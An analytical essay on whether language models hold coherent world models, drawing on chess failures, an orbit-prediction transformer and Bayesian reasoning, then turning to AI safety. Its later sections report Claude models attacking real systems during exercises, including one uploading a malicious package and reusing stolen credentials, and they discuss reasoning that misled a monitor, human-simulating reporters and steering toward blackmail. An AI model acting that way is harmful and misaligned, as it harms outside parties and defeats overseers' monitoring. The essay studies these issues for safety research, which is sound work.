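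Marcus's main example is chess. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen can't jump over a knight, then jumped a queen over a knight in a game. Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist, got OpenAI's o3 to play illegally after as few as four moves. Marcus argues that language models have no internal representation of the board to update, so they can imitate common openings but fail in the middle of a game, where there are too many possible positions to memorise.

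These failures are more relevant to language models than the orbit result is, but they don't show that the models have no internal representation of the board. In a typical middlegame position, only about 35 of the 4,032 possible pairs of starting and destination squares are legal moves, so a player who chose at random would almost always break the rules. A model that usually moves legally but sometimes jumps over a knight probably keeps track of part of the board. To find out how much, we would need to know what share of its moves are legal in positions it can't have memorised, which Marcus doesn't report.

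Marcus also describes a game of tic-tac-toe against xAI's Grok 3 with the letters Y and Z instead of X and O. Marcus won in four moves, and Grok kept playing as though the game weren't over. This is a better test than a chess opening because the new letters don't change the game, so a player with a good model of tic-tac-toe should cope easily.

According to Marcus, the Othello network was the only solid case of a generative AI system that reliably maintained and used a full model of even modest complexity. Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, published four months earlier, mentions similar evidence from transformers trained on chess moves and simple mazes. Those transformers were also specialised networks, so the evidence doesn't contradict Marcus's claim about general language models.

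### What training has to supply

Liu and colleagues treat the orbit failure as a problem to diagnose. If the bins, the error-free histories and the long context caused it, researchers know what to change.

Their results also suggest why ordinary training might not lead a network to learn a physical law. The networks that favoured the ellipse also predicted more accurately, so training to reduce prediction error did not push them towards Newton's method.

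Mitchell had earlier guessed that people form abstract models because their memory, processing speed and energy are limited, so they can't store as many specific rules as a language model can. Machines might need similar constraints. Cutting the context to two positions is one such constraint, and it led the orbit networks to encode the force better.

It is less clear how far the diagnosis applies to language models. Liu and colleagues suggest that the problem with bins may affect any training that uses tokens. But models such as Llama-2 write numbers as digits, so 3,500 and 3,501 share their first three tokens, whereas the orbit network initially had no information that neighbouring bins were related. Even with digits, some neighbouring numbers, such as 3,999 and 4,000, share no tokens. The result about context applies more directly, because language models also use long contexts. It suggests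 that a model asked to continue a series of positions will tend to fit a pattern to the whole series, which is consistent with evidence that language models often copy what followed similar stretches. But the remedy for orbits can't simply be applied to language models, because a language model limited to its last two tokens would be useless.

Liu and colleagues also speculate that a network that has learned the mechanism should predict correctly far outside its training data. They compare this to predicting the behaviour of a pink elephant after seeing only grey ones. Encoding the force doesn't show that the two-point network can do this, so it would still have to pass such a test.

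Peter Chang, a co-author of the orbit study, also presents it as a guide to better training. He told MIT that engineers are "really, really good at optimizing" a metric once they have one, so the inductive bias probe could help them develop models. But a network trained to do well on the probe's known worlds might not do better in unfamiliar ones. Researchers would therefore need to reserve some worlds for testing.

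### How much the two systems have in common

The orbit transformer and a language model share an architecture and an objective: both are transformers trained to predict the next token. Both can also use a long stretch of earlier tokens. These similarities support the argument that good prediction doesn't guarantee a law, because next-token training rewards any method that predicts well. They don't show that both systems end up with the same method, since that also depends on the following differences:

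| | Orbit transformer | Language model | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 109 million weights | Billions of weights or more | A larger network might learn what a small one doesn't |
| Variety of data | One kind of motion | Descriptions of many kinds of motion, and much else | One shortcut is less likely to work everywhere |
| Written laws | None | Textbooks and solved exercises | The model doesn't have to discover the law |
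| Numbers | 7,000 bins, unrelated at first | Often digits | Problems with bins may not carry over |
| Working | Must answer immediately | Can write out steps or run code | It can calculate with a law it has stated |

The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* points out that the orbit network is about 10,000 times smaller than the largest language models and might fail where a much larger one would succeed. That is possible, but size alone is a weak explanation. The network was large enough to predict orbits extremely well, and it had plenty of data for its size. It was trained on 20 billion tokens with 109 million weights, or about 180 tokens per weight, compared with about 29 for Llama-2-70B. A larger network trained on the same orbits might just fit ellipses more accurately.

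Variety in the training data is a better reason to expect a difference, because it changes which methods work. To test this, researchers could train one transformer on orbits alone and another on orbits, thrown balls and pendulums, with the same total number of tokens, then give both the same force test. If the second did much better, the orbit result would be a poor guide to models trained on varied data. If it did no better, that would be evidence against the narrower version of Sutskever's principle.

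The orbit experiment is less relevant to language models because they can read Newton's law and don't need to infer it from positions. But having access to the written law makes their own failures harder to excuse. Vafa makes this point about the three commercial models that couldn't fill in the missing forces.

The Algorithmic Bridge's essay also relies too heavily on the orbit result. It concludes that language models are insufficient but not defeated, and uses the study to explain why AI had not made a fundamental scientific discovery. Within a year, language models had found and proved the gluon formula that physicists had been looking for. The orbit network's failure did not reliably indicate whether they could do this.

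Another objection is that language models were never meant to model physics. In *LLMs are world models*, a physicist who writes as falkai argues that they model the world of written thought, where the text so far is the state and a prompt is an intervention. This world includes macroeconomics and advice about break-ups, and a robot that learned only by pushing objects would know nothing about either.

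A model can be good in one domain and poor in another. But if the world is text, then a world model only has to predict text well. By the same reasoning, the orbit transformer has an excellent model of the world of bin numbers. That leaves open the original question of whether it has also learned about the planets that the numbers describe. Similarly, Marcus concedes in a footnote that perhaps any sort of model qualifies if "state" is defined broadly enough.

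### How far the evidence should move a belief

We can compare these kinds of evidence with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a belief by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of the result if the belief is true divided by its probability if the belief is false.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that language models have world models, which is odds of 1 to 1. The orbit network might well fail in either case, so suppose that the probability of failure is 0.8 if language models have world models and 0.9 if they don't. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.9 = 0.89. The new odds are 0.89 to 1, or a probability of 47 per cent. The next table does the same for other results, again with invented numbers:

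| Result | Probability if language models have world models | Probability if they don't | A 50% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbit network fails | 0.8 | 0.9 | 47% |
| Orbit network succeeds | 0.2 | 0.1 | 67% |
| Language model fails a clear test | 0.3 | 0.8 | 27% |
| Language model passes a clear test | 0.7 | 0.2 | 78% |
| Language model fails a confusing test | 0.6 | 0.8 | 43% |

With these numbers, about eight independent failures like the orbit network's would lower the belief as much as one failure by a language model on a clear test. Repeated orbit failures wouldn't be independent if they all came from the same bins and long context.

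But a test of a language model isn't automatically strong evidence. Vafa's test with unnamed forces is closer to the last row than to the third, because a model with a good understanding of gravity might still fail it.

Finding a possible cause of a failure can also weaken the failure as evidence against world models. Before Liu and colleagues' work, someone might have thought that the orbit network had only a 0.5 probability of failing if language models have world models, and a 0.9 probability if they don't. The failure would then have lowered a 50 per cent belief in world models to 36 per cent. Learning that the bins and the long context could explain the failure is a reason to raise the 0.5, which brings the belief back up.

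However, the drop from 50 to 47 per cent leaves out the effect on people who infer a world model from fluent writing, and the orbit result matters most to them. Suppose someone starts at 50 per cent and thinks that a model would almost certainly write fluently if it had a world model (0.99), but would have only an even chance of doing so without one (0.5). Seeing fluent text raises their belief to 66 per cent. If they then decide, because of the orbit result, that good prediction without a world model is easier than they had thought, and change the 0.5 to 0.8, the same fluent text supports a belief of only 55 per cent.

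The calculation also applies to an older argument about Marcus's examples. Scott Alexander, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, points out that later versions of GPT quickly fixed most of the flaws Marcus had listed. Marcus replied that the improvements came mainly from more data about how people use words, and that GPT still lacked cognitive models.

Anyone who counts failures as evidence against world models has to count successes as evidence for them. If failing a clear test lowers the belief that a model has a world model to 27 per cent, passing it must raise that belief to 78 per cent. Marcus's reply is strongest for published tests, because a model may pass after training on the answers. If a model without a world model then has a 0.6 probability of passing, compared with 0.7 for a model with one, a pass raises the belief only to 54 per cent and a failure lowers it only to 43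 per cent. New tests are more informative, whether the model passes or fails, because it can't have trained on their answers.

### No model, a different model or a patchwork

A network that fails to apply Newton's law might have no world model, a different but adequate one, or a patchwork that works in some situations and not in others. The calculation so far has treated "has a world model" as a yes-or-no question, which hides these differences.

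The orbit network probably has a world model in the modest sense of tracking a state, because it predicted unfamiliar solar systems a hundred steps ahead, which a table of memorised orbits couldn't do. Ziming Liu argues that the orbit result doesn't rule out transformers as valid world models, because the network learned Kepler's model instead of Newton's. A model can be wrong in general but adequate for its purpose. Liu points out that Newton's formula for kinetic energy fails near the speed of light but works extremely well at ordinary speeds.

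Vafa and colleagues lean towards the view that their networks learned a patchwork. They conclude that the networks may rely on "coarsened" representations, which merge different states, or on needlessly complicated ones. The poor force predictions give this view some support, although the fine-tuning may have caused the errors.

A sudden kick could help distinguish the possibilities. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit instantly becomes 10 per cent faster without changing direction, which makes its year about 42 per cent longer. A network that computes forces needs only two positions after the kick to predict the new orbit. A network that fits a single ellipse to a long history would at first mix the old orbit with the new one, and its errors would shrink as more new positions arrived. A patchwork would probably make errors that varied from place to place and didn't fit any one ellipse.

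For language models, the answer may differ between domains. Mitchell compares the regular layouts of places and dates in word embeddings to maps. A model's ability to track who is doing what in a story is more like an orrery, because the situation changes. In early 2025, Mitchell knew of little evidence that language models contain detailed causal simulations, and concluded that claims of abstract world models were "not yet supported by strong evidence". Mitchell suspects that language models rely on rules of thumb on an enormous scale, but also thinks that people probably combine such rules with abstract models.

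This is compatible with much of the later evidence. The circles of months and rough maps of places that researchers have found in language models are maps in Mitchell's sense. They don't show how one state causes the next.

A patchwork can also look like a complete model until conditions change. Quanta Magazine compares researchers who look for a world model in a network to people who expect an elephant and find bits of snake, tree and rope. Its example is the Manhattan network that failed on detours. Quanta calls this network a language model, but researchers trained it only on routes, so the example illustrates a patchwork but doesn't show that ChatGPT has one.

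Marcus sets a higher standard for world models than most of these researchers. In *Muddles about models*, he accepted Gurnee and Tegmark's findings about places and dates but objected that correlations "aren't causal, semantic models". In January 2026, he wrote in *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun* that a world model needs explicit, structured and directly retrievable knowledge about things such as time, space and causality. He therefore also rejects LeCun's alternative to language models as another opaque neural network.

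By this standard, a transformer that passed every force test would still lack a world model if nobody could find explicit records inside it. The orbit result then adds almost nothing to the case against language models, because Marcus would reach the same conclusion however well the network performed. The standard may also exclude people. Nobody can point to the place in a brain that stores everything a person knows about a neighbour, yet Marcus considers world models central to human thinking.

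LeCun still judges a world model by whether it can predict the results of actions. Brown University (2026) reports that he wants to build such models from images, video, audio and scientific data instead of large amounts of text. The orbit transformer never had to predict the result of an action, so its failure is little evidence for or against this plan.

Vafa's recent talks treat the question as one of degree and measurement. The abstract of *Assessing AI's implicit world models* (Stanford University, 2026) describes working out what a model understands as a statistical inference problem. Two months later, in *Testing AI's Implicit World Models* (University of Waterloo, 2026), Vafa proposed three notions of an implicit world model, with applications from medical diagnosis to Newtonian mechanics. The abstract of the Waterloo talk starts from the premise that success on benchmarks often fails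 to predict how a model will behave in the real world.

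## Why coherent world models matter for AI safety

A coherent world model would make an AI system safer in some ways and more dangerous in others. Suppose a city lets an AI system run its water supply. If the system has a good model of pumps, valves and pressure, it should cope when engineers install a new kind of pump. The engineers might also be able to find its estimate of the pressure in each pipe and compare it with their gauges. But a model of the whole waterworks may also include the people in the control room. If the system has a goal they would object to, it can use the model to predict which readings would make them shut it down, and avoid producing them.

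A patchwork of rules of thumb would be worse at this kind of planning, but it would also be harder to trust. It could run the pumps well for years and then fail when a heatwave and a burst main happen on the same day. It could also mislead anyone who tries to read its beliefs from its activations. Pressure usually follows the time of day, so a probe that seems to read the pressure might be detecting the hour instead, in which case it would show normal pressure during the burst.

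### Agents that plan need a model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, capable agents must have a good world model, so developers can't avoid its dangers by leaving it out. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of how likely each action in each state is to lead to each possible next state, which is close to a simulator.

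The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and fixed probabilities. The agent sees the full state, can get from any state to any other, and always has at least two actions available. Its goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, where δ is its failure rate. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's design or training. Anyone who can query the agent's choices can then calculate an estimate of each probability P, and the error is at most

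√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

In the proof, the agent faces either-or choices. For example, suppose a lever opens a door 70 per cent of the time. The agent must choose at the start whether to succeed if the door opens more than 50 times in 100 pulls or if it opens at most 50 times. A competent agent picks "more than 50". The tester then raises the threshold, and the agent should switch to "at most" near 70. The tester can use the switching point to work out the probability that the agent's behaviour implies.

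If an agent is as good as possible at goals with up to 100 sub-goals, the formula puts the estimate for the lever within about 0.065 of the true 0.7. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate must have an equally accurate model if it keeps up that rate on goals with 1,000 sub-goals. But for an event that happens 1 per cent of the time, the first agent's estimate can be off by 0.014, so it may be zero. An agent can therefore be extremely competent by this definition even if its model leaves out a rare failure, such as a valve jamming.

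Richens and colleagues also proved that the result doesn't extend to agents that care only about the outcome of their next action. Even if such an agent is perfect, an observer can't learn anything useful about the probabilities from its choices.

Language-model agents don't fit all of these assumptions, since they usually see only part of their surroundings and often act with some randomness. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to both cases and to less general agents. A particular language model may still not be competent enough for the theorem to apply. In experiments, though, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate world models even from agents that strongly violated the competence requirement.

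The theorem supports the worry about planning more than the hope of readable beliefs. It implies that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a model, but not that the network stores the model in one place or in a form a probe could find. An impossibly large table listing the right action for every history and goal would also satisfy the theorem. Overseers might therefore be unable to read a coherent model from the activations of an agent that plans as well as if it had one.

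### A vault, a camera and two reporters

Reading a model's knowledge is difficult even if the knowledge is there. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. Another searches for the sequence whose predicted video people like best.

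Some sequences lead to a good video because they keep the diamond safe, and others because they replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor has to account for the tampering in some form to get the video right, but people see only the video. They could install more cameras, but the search might then find a plan that fools those too.

A natural solution is to train a *reporter*, an extra output that answers questions about the vault using the predictor's internal computations. People can only supply correct answers in cases they understand, so they would train the reporter on those and hope that it also answers honestly in harder cases. The trouble is that two very different reporters would do equally well in training. A *direct translator* converts what the predictor has worked out into an answer. A *human simulator* works out what a person who watched the video would believe,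 and gives that as its answer. Their answers to "Is the diamond still there?" would be:

| Situation | In training? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe and visible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it in full view | Yes | No | No |
| A convincing fake has replaced it | No | No | Yes |

Training favours neither the direct translator nor the human simulator if all the training answers are correct. But if the people who write the answers sometimes make mistakes, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces those mistakes.

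In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center describes the core difficulty as learning to map an AI system's model of the world onto a human's. For instance, the predictor might record what is at each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the robber's bag". A direct translator has to find the diamond in that record and work out that it is inside the bag.

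This assumes that the predictor has a single model to translate. Christiano and colleagues mostly analyse a simplified predictor that calculates probabilities in a network of linked variables. They accept that a real one would be messier and might use different models in different situations, and they expect this to make an honest reporter harder to train, if anything. If the predictor were a patchwork of separate rules, the rule that predicts the video might imply that the diamond is a fake while another implies that it is real, so there would be no single answer to what the system knows.

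### Pain, emotion and the words around them

Probes can also give the right answers for the wrong reason. Barenholtz found that word associations explain much of the success of probes for pain and emotion, as they do for places and dates. These probes matter for safety because developers might use them to monitor a model. They also come up in debates about whether AI systems can suffer.

Tagliabue and colleagues' pain study compared sentences such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:" with controls about fear, sadness and other states. They looked for a direction in the activations of 25 language models that separates the two groups. On new sentences, the direction ranked a random pain sentence above a random control 91 to 100 per cent of the time. Counting keywords achieved 73 per cent, and static word vectors achieved 85 to 88 per cent, about halfway between keyword counting and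 the direction. The direction also separated pain from intense positive experiences in every model, but the word vectors' score fell to 66 to 71 per cent on this task, so word associations don't explain everything the models encode.

Tagliabue and colleagues had also argued that the direction represents pain specifically, because it had little in common with the direction for fear. In a second version of their paper, they showed that this small overlap depended on their choice of controls. They had calculated the pain direction by subtracting the average of all the controls, which included the fear sentences. When they subtracted neutral sentences instead, the cosine between pain and fear rose from 0.12 to 0.58. Barenholtz found the same pattern in static word vectors.

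For emotion, Barenholtz examined a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues. They had asked for stories that convey an emotion without naming it, so that a probe couldn't rely on the name, but they didn't release the stories. Barenholtz instead used 709 stories that another language model had written from the same instructions. Averaged word vectors identified the right one of twelve emotions in 41 to 51 per cent of new stories, compared with 8 per cent for guessing. A story that leaves out the word "desperate" can still contain words associated with desperation, as in the original study's example about a man who has lost his job and faces arrest, and whose wife has left him.

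A monitor for desperation could therefore respond to the subject of a text and raise a false alarm when a model summarises a sad novel. It could also miss desperation in a model that reasons in calm, technical language.

Both studies also include evidence that this baseline can't address, because static word vectors don't take actions. The researchers changed what models did by steering them, which means adding a direction to their activations. Emotion directions affected how often Claude resorted to blackmail or flattery, and models steered with the pain direction chose actions that deleted a user's photos or the models' own weights. Barenholtz thinks such results are among the most likely to provide evidence about the models themselves.

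Steering shows that a direction affects a model's behaviour, but the effect could still come from word associations. A pain direction linked to "hurt" and "worthless" might push the model towards self-destructive choices only because such choices often follow those words. Researchers could test this by splitting the direction into the part they can predict from static word vectors and the part they can't, then steering with each separately.

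### A real internet that the model called simulated

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

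Throughout the exercise, Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the exercise, only 1 per cent of the model's actions were followed by a clear description of the evidence as real.

Part of this gap may be reasonable, since the separate copies hadn't read a prompt that ruled out internet access. But that doesn't explain why the model's answers changed over time. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model decided to upload the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88 per cent of its answers. About 180 actions later, the figure was about 15 per cent, although the evidence that the internet was real had only grown.

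This could be because the model has a patchwork world model and judges the same evidence differently depending on what came before. A reminder to stay within the task made Mythos 5 stop 90 per cent of the time when it came last in the prompt, but only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. Or the model could have understood its situation fairly accurately while writing reasoning that justified carrying on. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, but doesn't rule out that its stated confidence was insincere. In July, the company said that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now regrets making such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they had written.

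More accurate beliefs might not have prevented the attacks. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic also edited the Mythos 5 record at the point just before the model committed to the upload, to make the internet look more real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of them. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package there.

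Anthropic also tested a monitor that checks a model's written reasoning for sabotage and recklessness. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. The people watching the vault have the same problem when they rely on video that the system can influence.

### Translating activations into words

If a model's written reasoning can mislead, overseers need another source of evidence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's tools, the natural language autoencoder, which is built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate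 reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions, although the descriptions did become more informative as training went on.

In the Mythos 5 record, 234 actions came with an explicit statement that the environment was simulated. For 44 of these, the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool's descriptions are sometimes made up.

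In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic is investing in such tools anyway. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write may become less useful. Anthropic already runs monitors on its products based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood in its *Technical primer* (2026).

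### What known answers could add

Tests with known answers could supply error rates for these tools. The 44 descriptions are stronger evidence if the tool rarely produces such descriptions by mistake. With a false alarm rate of 15 per cent, we should expect about 35 such descriptions among 234 actions even if the model had no doubts, compared with two or three at a rate of 1 per cent. Researchers could estimate the rate by running the same model in sealed-off exercises that look obviously artificial and counting how often the tool still describes them as real.

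In one such test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, so the correct diagnosis was known. Agents with the translation tool did better than those without it. This checks the final diagnosis but not each description along the way. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, come closer to testing individual readings. They compared several simpler tools by how reliably each reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), also favours measuring progress by results on test tasks.

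Researchers can know the truth about the world without knowing what a model represents. Anthropic's investigators knew that the internet was real, but not whether Mythos 5 had represented it as real. The Othello teams dealt with this problem by editing the network's internal representation of the board.

A small text game could do something similar for translation tools. Suppose a language model has to remember which of two boxes contains a coin. Someone moves the coin from box A to box B, but a guard's camera still shows it in A. If the model reliably picks B in many such games, it must be keeping track of the coin. A tool that translates the model's knowledge should report that the coin is in B, while a tool that behaves like the human simulator would give the guard's answer, A.

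Two controls would make the result more convincing. The first is to give the same story to a separate language model that has no access to the activations. If it describes the coin's location equally well, the tool may only be paraphrasing the story. The second is to replace the activations with ones from a game in which the coin is in A. If both the tool's description and the original model's choice switch to A, the tool is probably reading information that the model uses.

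An error rate from such games might not apply to a real investigation. A game takes a few hundred words, while the runs in Anthropic's incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of work. Mythos 5's written beliefs also shifted during its run. Researchers could make the games gradually longer and see whether the tool's error rate rises. If it does, a good score on short games would be a poor reason to trust the tool's account of a long run.
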